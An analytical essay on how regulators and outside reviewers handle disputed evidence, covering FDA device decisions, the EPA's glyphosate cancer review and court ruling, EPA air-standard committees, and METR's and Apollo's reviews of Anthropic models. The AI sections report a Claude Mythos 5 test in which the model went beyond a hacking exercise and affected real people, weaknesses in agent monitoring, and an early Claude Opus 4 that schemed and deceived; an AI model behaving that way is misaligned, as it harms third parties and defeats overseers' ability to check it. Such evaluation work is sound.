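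Part of the difficulty was that authorisation shifts the burden of proof. Before authorisation, the company has to make the case, and the FDA can refuse if the data are ambiguous. Afterwards, the agency has to justify withdrawing authorisation, and the same ambiguous data favour the company. An official who authorises a product in the hope of learning more later therefore makes it harder for the agency to act if the data remain ambiguous.

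The dispute over the stimulator never reached a court. In January 2005 a drug-centre reviewer asked colleagues whether the FDA would withdraw the device if a study after approval turned out negative. That July the agency told the senators that it had no agreement with Cyberonics about withdrawal. The stimulator was still approved for depression when the RECOVER trial missed its main goal two decades later. In the meantime, Medicare had been able to limit the device's use simply by declining to pay for it.

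## Glyphosate, fine particles and ozone: the EPA and its scientific advisers

The Menaflex case went to court over whether the FDA had the power to reverse its own decision. Courts reviewing the EPA's disputes with its advisers mostly ask whether the agency gave a coherent reason for not following the advice, which the panels' long reports make easier to judge. The EPA's disputes over the weedkiller glyphosate and two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, were largely about how far to trust studies of people exposed to these substances in everyday life.

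### Two EPA offices read the glyphosate evidence

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the Roundup that Monsanto has sold since the 1970s, is the most heavily used weedkiller in the United States. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", relying partly on studies linking it to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. In *NRDC v. USEPA* (2022), Judge Friedland wrote that tens of thousands of people with the disease had sued Monsanto since the IARC classification.

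The EPA's pesticide office was already reviewing glyphosate, as the law requires it to do for every pesticide at least once every 15 years. Its cancer committee looked at the evidence in September 2015 and concluded that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer in people. The pesticide office then asked the agency's research office for comments.

Egeghy, a scientist in the research office, replied that November in a memo, *Review of the Office of Pesticide Programs (OPP) draft glyphosate risk assessment* (2015). He was not a neutral reader, because he had helped to write IARC's report, although he missed the meeting where the classification was chosen. Even so, he conceded points to both sides. He agreed that only a few studies of people had found a link, that the link was weak, and that researchers who test many pesticides against many cancers will find some links by chance.

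Egeghy objected to how the pesticide office handled memory errors. Most of the studies asked people with and without cancer which pesticides they had used. The office argued that people with cancer search their memories harder, which creates false links. Egeghy thought it more likely that everyone remembered badly, which blurs the difference between users and non-users and so tends to hide a real effect. He also thought the office was treating any human evidence short of proof as nearly worthless, and noted that critics might compare this with the reasoning that kept lead paint on sale in the United States until 1978.

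The EPA and IARC disagreed partly because they looked at different studies. IARC included tests of whole weedkillers, which also contain surfactants (detergent-like additives), while the EPA's committee used only tests of glyphosate itself. Egeghy called the EPA's choice a reasonable way to isolate the chemical, but pointed out that people come into contact with the mixture. IARC set aside five long-term animal studies done for manufacturers because the published account gave too little data.

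In December 2015 the research office formally objected to the "not likely" finding. It wrote that the pesticide office seemed to sort human studies into "causal" and "not causal", although the EPA's own guidelines recognise degrees in between. The pesticide office kept the finding and in September 2016 sent the Scientific Advisory Panel on pesticides a draft paper defending it.

### The panel's argument over the human studies

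Fifteen scientists met for four days in December 2016. The EPA had also chosen the epidemiologist Peter Infante but dropped him after the trade group CropLife America questioned his objectivity, according to *Glyphosate panel split on chemical's carcinogenicity* (Davies, 2016). Infante spoke as a member of the public instead and said that glyphosate was a likely human carcinogen. With the peptide panel, by contrast, critics complained that industry had too many seats.

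The members of the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel (2017), named after the federal pesticide law, agreed that there was no reliable evidence linking glyphosate to solid tumours, leukaemia or Hodgkin's lymphoma. They also agreed that glyphosate probably does not damage genes when swallowed. They disagreed about non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in people and tumours in rats and mice.

Pooled analyses of the human studies found a 30% to 50% higher risk of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma among people who had used glyphosate. Some of the EPA's scientific advisers thought this reflected a real link, because the estimates were similar across studies and some studies found more disease among heavier users. Others attributed the increase to faulty memory and other exposures on farms. Farmers had high rates of lymphoma decades before glyphosate existed, perhaps because of viruses and other exposures from livestock. The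 Agricultural Health Study, the only one that recorded pesticide use before anyone fell ill, found no significant link.

The doubters also argued that if glyphosate caused lymphoma at the tiny doses farmers absorb, it would have to be about 100,000 times as potent in people as in laboratory rats. They knew of no precedent for such a difference.

The Agricultural Health Study was weaker evidence than it looked because its published results covered only a short follow-up. Comparing sprayers with other people can also easily miss a real effect if sprayers take in hardly more glyphosate than everyone else. The EPA estimated that people who spray glyphosate absorb 0.02 to 0.03 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while its high-end estimate for a toddler, from food alone, was 0.47. The panel wanted studies of workers who make or handle glyphosate in bulk, and some members were surprised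 that the EPA had not asked manufacturers for any.

### The panel's argument over the rodent studies

The EPA had 15 rodent studies, an unusually large number. Several contained apparent increases in tumours, and members drew opposite conclusions from the same results. Three tumours in male mice illustrate the problem:

| Tumour | Reason to suspect glyphosate | Reason to suspect chance |
|---|---|---|
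| Haemangiosarcoma (blood vessels) | Four cases in one study, all in the highest-dose group | No cases in a study with about five times the dose, and no pattern in another |
| Malignant lymphoma | Significant increases with dose in two studies | At nearly the same dose, 5 of 51 mice had it in one study and 0 of 50 in the other |
| Kidney tubule tumours | A tumour found in only 0.14% of untreated male mice of this strain | The increase with dose was not quite significant (p = 0.065) |

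The best argument for chance came from looking at all the studies together. Researchers check each study for dozens of tumour types in both sexes, so about one test in twenty will look significant at the usual 5% level even if glyphosate does nothing. Joseph Haseman, a statistician who spoke on Monsanto's behalf, calculated that the number of significant increases was no larger than chance would produce, and a panel member reached the same conclusion in a separate analysis. Some tumours also decreased significantly. In one study, female mice had fewer benign lung tumours at higher doses (p = 0.00058), though nobody suggested that glyphosate prevents them.

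Members on the other side replied that the studies differed too much for a failure to repeat a result to mean much. The studies lasted 16 to 26 months and used different numbers of animals. Even among untreated male mice, 64% had pituitary tumours in one study and none did in three others. These members preferred to pool the studies statistically, and a pooled analysis by Christopher Portier, submitted as a public comment, supported them.

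Chance seems the better explanation for most of the individual tumours. The lymphoma results are harder to dismiss, because two studies found an increase and lymphoma is also the cancer that glyphosate is suspected of causing in people.

### Where the panel split and where it did not

The EPA's guidelines offer five descriptions for a chemical: carcinogenic, likely to be carcinogenic, suggestive evidence, inadequate information, and not likely to be carcinogenic. Some members agreed with "not likely", others wanted "suggestive evidence", and a third group was comfortable with neither and proposed phrases such as "equivocal". The report does not give the number in each group. In its reply, the EPA (2019) stressed that no member had favoured either of the two strongest descriptions. That was true and counts against IARC's classification, but the EPA had chosen the most reassuring of the five,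 and the report records that "many" members thought it had not shown convincingly that glyphosate was harmless.

The panel members agreed more about the EPA's methods. The panel concluded that the EPA had departed from its own 2005 cancer guidelines in several ways, and two of its criticisms were about statistics.

The first disagreement was about which statistical test a tumour finding had to pass. A pairwise test compares one dose group with the untreated group, while a trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups. Under the guidelines, a significant result on either test is enough to rule out chance as the explanation, but the EPA discounted findings that were significant only on the trend test.

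The haemangiosarcomas show why this matters. With 50 mice in each group, the pairwise comparison is 0 of 50 against 4 of 50. If four tumours fell at random among those 100 mice, the probability that all four would land in the treated group is

$$\frac{\binom{50}{4}}{\binom{100}{4}} \approx 0.059$$

which just misses the 5% level. The trend test also uses the groups in between, which had no tumours either, and gives p = 0.002. The EPA's rule therefore turned a strong statistical result into a negative one.

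The second criticism concerned historical controls, which are records of how often untreated animals of the same strain develop each tumour. They can weaken a finding if the tumour is common anyway, or strengthen it if the tumour is very rare. The panel found that the EPA had used them only to weaken findings. In a 2015 example from Egeghy's memo, the pesticide office discounted pancreatic tumours in rats partly because their number was within the historical range, but it gave the kidney tumours in mice no extra weight for being rare.

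Many members also objected to the EPA giving little weight to tumours seen at or above 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, which it called the limit dose.

### How the court used the panel's criticism

The pesticide office changed little in response. EPA's *Revised Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2017) kept the "not likely" finding, and in January 2020 the agency issued an interim decision that glyphosate's approved uses posed no risks to human health. Farmworker and environmental groups sued. On June 17, 2022, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously set aside the human-health part of the decision.

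The legal test was whether "substantial evidence" supported the EPA's conclusion. An agency can pass it even when the same evidence would also support the opposite conclusion, but its reasoning has to be consistent. The judges' main objection was based on the EPA's own paper, in which the agency wrote that it could not reach a conclusion about glyphosate and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The EPA's guidelines reserve "not likely" for cases in which the data are "robust" enough to show no basis for concern. The judges reasoned that if the EPA could not tell whether glyphosate causes this cancer, it had not shown that the chemical probably doesn't.

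When the judges examined the rodent studies, they compared, for each disputed point, the guidelines, the EPA's method, the objection in the panel's report and the agency's answer. After the panel objected to how the EPA used historical controls, the agency acknowledged the concern and added more of the data, but still used them only to discount tumours. On the choice of tests, the EPA answered that one significant result does not prove that a chemical caused a tumour. That is correct, but it does not explain why a non-significant pairwise test should count against a tumour finding that was significant in the trend test.

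The judges found that the EPA had misread the limit dose in its testing rules. The rules say the highest dose "need not exceed" 1,000 milligrams. Researchers may therefore stop at that dose, but the rule gives no reason to ignore tumours in a study that went higher. The EPA had also pointed out that people absorb at most about 7 milligrams. The judges replied that, under the guidelines, the agency considers human exposure only after deciding whether a chemical can cause cancer.

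The court used the panel's views as expert evidence on whether the EPA had followed its own guidelines, a question on which the members had mostly agreed. It did not have to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer or which half of the panel was right. The judges made the panel sound more united than it was about high doses. They quoted the criticism on this point as the panel's own, but the report's summary attributes it to many members and records that others thought such doses could overwhelm an animal's normal defences. The court could probably have reached the same result from the guidelines alone.

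The pesticide office's best defence was that so many tests were bound to produce some false positives, but this argument played almost no part in the ruling. Panel members who agreed with the office had complained that its draft neglected the argument and gave only one sentence to the failure to repeat results. A court reviews the reasons an agency gave, so the office may have lost partly because it ignored their advice.

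The ruling left glyphosate on the market. The judges thought cancelling its registration would be disproportionate, and accepted that the EPA might reach the same conclusion again with a different explanation. The EPA then withdrew the rest of the interim decision.

### Glyphosate in 2026

More than four years later, the EPA has not replaced the finding. An updated risk assessment is due early in 2027, and on September 22, 2026, the agency and the Department of Health and Human Services announced a plan to widen the evidence for that assessment (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*).

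In November researchers at the National Institutes of Health, part of that department, released three analyses, not yet peer reviewed, that link glyphosate to cancer. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Center for Biological Diversity, contrasted them with the pesticide office's position and said that outside scientists never review the EPA's cancer findings. That is wrong for glyphosate, because the 2016 panel reviewed the finding in detail. It would be fairer to criticize the EPA for making few changes afterwards.

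On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court gave the EPA's judgement more legal force by siding with Monsanto in a case brought by John Durnell of Missouri. The case was about who decides what a pesticide label says and whether federal law overrides claims under state law (Johnson, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*). The ruling blocked thousands of lawsuits that accused the company of failing to warn users about cancer. The majority relied on the EPA's approval of a Roundup label without such a warning, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026).

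The two rulings are in tension. The Ninth Circuit found the EPA's reasoning about cancer inadequate but left the registration alone, and the Supreme Court then treated the approved label as decisive. The choice of description that divided the panel also matters more now, because juries can no longer act as a second check on a missing warning. Lawyers in the 2022 case told the judges that a more worrying description usually leads to more protective measures, such as label requirements. The 2027 assessment will therefore matter more than the last one did.

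### The duty to explain a departure on air standards

One member of the glyphosate panel defended the weak human findings by comparing them to those for air pollution, where the relative risks are just as small, about 1.03 for short-term exposure and 1.25 for long-term, and scientists accepted them before they understood the mechanism. The EPA's next big dispute over human studies was about air pollution.

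The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits for common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and to review each limit every five years. EPA staff first summarise the science, then write a policy assessment of the limits the evidence could support. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) reviews both documents and advises the administrator. By law, the committee must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency.

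If the EPA proposes a limit that differs "in any important respect" from what this committee recommended, it must explain why, a protection that FDA panels lack. A court can then examine the explanation.

Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington show how far the EPA must go in explaining why it departs from its committee's advice. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had advised 13 to 14. The court sent the decision back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 was safe enough. In 2008 the EPA set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, although the committee had advised 60 to 70, and the court upheld that limit in 2013. The committee had not made clear whether its range was a scientific finding or a view about how cautious to be. An administrator must give scientific reasons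 for rejecting a scientific finding, but may disagree with the committee about the right level of caution.

The duty protects only the committee. An administrator who departs from the staff's policy assessment while agreeing with the committee owes no such explanation.

### Fine particles in 2019

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. They come from sources such as engines, power stations and fires. The annual limit had been 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air since 2012. In September 2019 the staff's draft policy assessment concluded that the evidence called this limit into question and could justify one as low as 8.

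They pointed to very large studies that had found higher death rates among people breathing more particles, even in places that already met the limit. Studies using different methods and populations gave similar results, and laboratory work suggested plausible ways for particles to damage the heart and lungs.

Most of the committee disagreed. Its chair, the statistician Tony Cox, argued that the staff had not shown that cutting fine particles below 12 micrograms per cubic metre would reduce deaths. People in more polluted places differ from people elsewhere in income, smoking and health, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for those differences. Researchers also usually estimate a person's exposure from an address, which adds error. The committee had earlier criticised the staff's science review for lacking a systematic method and for poorly explaining its judgements about causation.

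These weaknesses are real, and they grow at low concentrations, where the expected effect is small. But researchers can't randomly assign people to decades of dirtier air, so requiring evidence from randomized trials would rule out almost any limit based on long-term deaths. A minority of the committee agreed with the staff.

By then the committee had changed considerably. In 2017 the EPA had barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees, a policy that courts rejected in 2020. In 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then acting administrator, dismissed the group of about 20 specialists who advised the committee on fine particles. In April 2019 the committee asked for that group back, or one with similar expertise. Wheeler instead offered a pool of consultants who answered written questions. The dismissed specialists met anyway in October 2019, without the EPA, and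 recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic meter.

In December 2020 EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler kept the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. He went against his staff's assessment but agreed with most of the advisory committee, so the duty to explain a departure from the committee's advice did not apply.

### Ozone in 2023

The positions were reversed in the ozone dispute. Ground-level ozone forms when sunlight acts on pollution from vehicles and industry, and it irritates the lungs. The EPA set the limit at 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours, in 2015, and Wheeler kept it in 2020. His successor, Michael Regan, dismissed the committee in March 2021, appointed a new one that June and reopened both the ozone and fine-particle standards.

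The staff again favoured keeping the limit at 70 parts per billion. They put most weight on experiments in which healthy adults breathed measured amounts of ozone in a chamber while exercising for several hours. At a little above 70, volunteers had reduced lung function and symptoms such as coughing. At 60, some had slightly reduced lung function but no clear symptoms. The staff thought 70 left a reasonable margin, since few people exercise outdoors for that long on the worst days. They had also concluded that the evidence linking ozone to deaths was weaker than the EPA had previously thought.

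In June 2023 six of the seven committee members recommended a limit of 55 to 60. They thought the staff relied too heavily on the chamber experiments, which used healthy adults and so provide little evidence about children with asthma. Studies of hospital visits and asthma attacks, which include such children, had found harm on days when ozone was below the existing limit.

Each side had a sensible point. The experiments show cause and effect clearly, but they did not test the people of most concern. The community studies include those people, but ozone tends to rise along with heat and other pollutants, so its own effect is harder to isolate.

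In August 2023 Regan followed neither group and moved the question into a new full review. This left the limit at 70 for the time being, as the staff had favoured. He didn't have to answer the committee formally, because the duty to explain applies to proposals and he had not made one. An administrator can therefore avoid that duty by delaying a proposal.

### How much of the reversal was membership

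The two committees considered both pollutants, which allows a rough test:

| Pollutant and limit | EPA staff in both periods | Committee of 2019–20 | Committee of 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 12 micrograms | Evidence calls the limit into question | Most would keep it | All would lower it, most to between 8 and 10 |
| Ozone, 70 parts per billion | Keep it | Most would keep it | All but one would lower it, to between 55 and 60 |

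The staff reached different conclusions for the two pollutants and kept them under two administrators from different parties. Each committee reached the same conclusion for both pollutants, and that conclusion reversed when the members changed. Only two people, James Boylan and Mark Frampton, served on both committees.

New evidence can explain little of the committee's reversal on ozone, because the 2023 review used essentially the same summary of the science as the 2020 review. Newer studies, which the staff had added by 2022, may explain part of the reversal on fine particles. But the staff and the dismissed specialists had already doubted the fine-particle limit in 2019. Changes in the committee's membership therefore probably account for nearly all of the reversal on ozone and most of the reversal on fine particles.

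The scientific dispute was still real. The outcome changed because the members held different views about what counts as evidence of cause. Most of the first committee distrusted observational studies of people, while most of the second were willing to base limits on them. Lianne Sheppard, who chaired the second committee, had also served on the glyphosate panel. An administrator who picks the members can in effect decide what counts as evidence of cause without having to defend that decision in public.

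Both committees can also look unusual compared with earlier ones. The first was less worried about fine particles than the committee that had recommended lowering the limit from 15 to between 13 and 14. The second wanted a lower ozone limit than the 60 to 70 that committees had recommended before the 2008 and 2015 decisions. Critics of the first committee said it lacked expertise in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, and critics of the second said it had no members from industry.

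### The later course of both limits

In February 2024 Regan lowered the annual limit for fine particles to 9 micrograms, within the range most of the committee wanted. He kept the daily limit at 35, although most members had advised 25 to 30. This time the EPA's proposal had departed from the committee's advice, so the agency had to give reasons. It argued that the stricter annual limit would also lower most daily peaks.

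Kentucky and other states challenged the new annual limit in the appeals court in Washington. In January 2025, after the change of administration, the EPA dismissed the committee's members again. That November it asked the court to strike down its own limit, arguing that the previous leadership had tightened it without the full review the law requires. The court could accept this procedural argument without deciding whether the staff or either committee had interpreted the studies correctly.

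Regan never changed the ozone limit, so there was no such reversal. The five-year schedule called for the next decision by the end of 2025, and the limit was still 70 parts per billion when that date passed.

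## AI developers and their outside reviewers

The EPA must explain why when it proposes an air standard that departs from its clean air committee's advice. Companies that build advanced AI models have much more freedom. Their own safety teams test a model, much as a regulator's staff would, and outside evaluators sometimes review the work, but a company executive decides whether to release it. The company also usually chooses the outside evaluators and what they see, although government institutes and new audit rules are starting to change that.

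The best-documented disagreements are between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR reviewed at least five of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. In the two most recent reviews, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but did not accept important parts of the reasoning.

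### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its own models. One risk it assesses is that a model will act on aims its developers did not intend, known as misalignment, in settings where it could do a lot of damage. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

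One incident that summer happened during a UK AI Security Institute test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of a hacking exercise. In nine of them, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. The runs are therefore good evidence of how the model was inclined to behave, but weaker evidence of what ordinary customers would have encountered.

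Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests the "low" rating on eight claims, mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. They fall into roughly three groups:

- **Ability.** The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
- **Inclination.** The misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is very unlikely if it would show up everywhere, or should do little harm if it would show up only in some situations.
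- **Safeguards.** If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have built misalignment in on purpose.

Anthropic thought its safeguards were "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model were misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing. The low risk rating therefore depends a lot on the claim that this kind of hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

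Anthropic gave four arguments against hidden misalignment in the models: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training these models had received, and its tests of the finished models. It judged that each argument made hidden misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these probably aren't. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests on those models worked, and the tests of the new ones are presumably similar. A model that could hide its aims from such tests would undermine both arguments.

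The company acknowledged much of this. It listed, among other limitations, that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believed and might recognise tests more often.

### METR accepts the verdict but not the grounds

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

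METR and Anthropic therefore shared one ground, the models' limited abilities, and disagreed about how much the others added. This may seem academic when both sides arrive at "low", but it affects how long the verdict will last. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough ability to do serious harm, and safeguards that fail. The overall risk is then roughly the product of three probabilities. The numbers below are invented, and neither organisation has published anything like them:

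| Assessor and model | Misaligned | Able to do serious harm | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, current model | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Developer, more able model | 2% | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Reviewer, more able model | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

The two assessors agree exactly about the current model, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten once both accept that the next one could do serious harm. If METR is right about the grounds for Anthropic's "low" rating, that rating applies only to models that existed in July 2026, and improvements in ability will quickly use up the margin.

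METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk but disagreed about the evidence, whereas the FDA's two offices largely agreed about how good the evidence on rosiglitazone was and disagreed about what to do. The glyphosate ruling is closer to the METR case, since the judges faulted the EPA's reasoning while accepting that it might reach the same conclusion again. However, a court can make an agency start over, while METR can only publish its assessment.

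### A recurring dispute over how much the tests can detect

METR had made related criticisms before. In October 2025 Anthropic tried out the format with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk from its deployed models as very low but "not fully negligible". The company published two reviews alongside it, one by its employees Ziegler and Hubinger and the other METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of the argument.

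The next review, in March 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) and Anthropic disagreed about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to catch a misaligned model if there was one.

The value of a clean test result depends heavily on the tests' sensitivity, the share of misaligned models they catch. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model is misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If they catch half, it falls only to 11%. Two assessors can therefore look at the same clean result and reasonably disagree by about a factor of five, and more results from the same tests won't resolve the disagreement. They would need to try the tests on models deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic has experience with such training, but a model made misaligned on purpose may be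 easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

Safeguards are easier to examine directly. METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Attacking the systems gives better evidence than reading the company's description of them, though three weeks is not long and the test covered only some of the systems.

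Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. One weakness was Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 staff. Employees who use a model every day know a lot about its limits, but 16 is a small sample, and they work for the company whose claim their answers support.

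METR reviewed a first version of the report and then an updated one, since Anthropic planned to revise it. METR said it expected the public report to resemble the updated version and promised another review if the final wording changed its opinion. FDA panels lack this useful follow-up. A panel normally votes once, and companies often produce new analyses afterwards that its members never see.

### What METR saw and what the public saw

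For the October 2026 review, METR had only Anthropic's internal risk report. It did not examine the underlying data or test the models for the review, which Jurkovic and colleagues described as relatively lightweight.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and some of them led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the three main grounds for the rating. A company can have sensible reasons to withhold details of weaknesses in a security system, but Anthropic could have told readers how serious it thought the weaknesses were overall without helping an attacker.

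Some of the problems did become public. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several topics from the August report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. That training matters because overseers read the reasoning to see what a model is doing, and grading may make it a less accurate record.

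Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR said it changed none of its conclusions during the publication process, although it made minor edits after feedback from the company. I see no reason to doubt this. But a veto can affect what reviewers choose to write even if nobody uses it, and the public would not normally hear about a review that a company had blocked.

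The terms were already changing. On October 15, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that there were six evaluators and that the company could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. That power mattered in METR's next assessment.

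### How fast AI was speeding up research

The August report also covered AI systems that help build their successors. If these systems speed up research enough, a company's models could become dangerous faster than its safety work can keep up. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects the speed-up.

In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of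 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate but left out that the estimate was almost at the threshold and that the company couldn't rule out having crossed it. The FDA's published summary of the vagus nerve stimulator similarly misled readers by omission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are consistent because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the risk is high.

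METR's evidence came from a much deeper investigation between August 12 and October 29. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

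The benchmark part of the estimate used Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

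METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up and, by its own subjective estimate, attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. At the ends of METR's plausible range, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6. A careful assessor could therefore put AI's contribution above or below a factor of two, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it either. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon still has to wait for the result.

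The public can check little of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

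Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could make the danger worse, which is rarely true of data from a drug trial. But the secrecy also protects the company from competitors and criticism, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

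On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This time the company adopted METR's conclusion, or one close to it, but not METR's reasons.

If the July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic was late to recognise it, but if the company met the threshold only because of what it now expects, the August report was not in error. METR's finding that a crossing in July was "plausible" isn't strong enough to settle which is true. The filing gave the public a reason for the change, but readers would need the redacted evidence to judge whether it was the right one.

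### Whether METR can act as a check

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. He argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

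He is right about authority. A bank supervisor's powers come from law, whereas METR's depend on an agreement. His point about staffing is also somewhat persuasive. Six people are examining a company whose internal systems change constantly, while more than a dozen FDA reviewers worked on the vagus nerve stimulator alone.

His argument about closeness is harder to assess. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR discloses on its website that it accepts access and usage credits from several AI developers, and it would be less able to do its work without them. But it has called one Anthropic argument inadequate and another "far from adequate", which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. None of these criticisms involved telling Anthropic to hold back a product it wanted to sell, though, so they don't show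 how the relationship would survive such a dispute.

The FDA faces a similar problem with specialists who treat a rare disease, since they know the most about it and are the least detached. Few people outside AI companies have the expertise to review their systems. In the EconoTimes report, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help most with independence, because a second evaluator could run them and get a different result.

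### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic. It found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it to customers or inside the company.

Anthropic published Apollo's advice in May 2025 in the model's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a release. It accepted that the findings were probably accurate for the early version Apollo tested. It said that this version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, which its own testers had also noticed, and that Apollo's scenarios typically told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic then continued training and released a later version, having concluded from its own tests that this one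 was about as safe in this respect as models already on the market.

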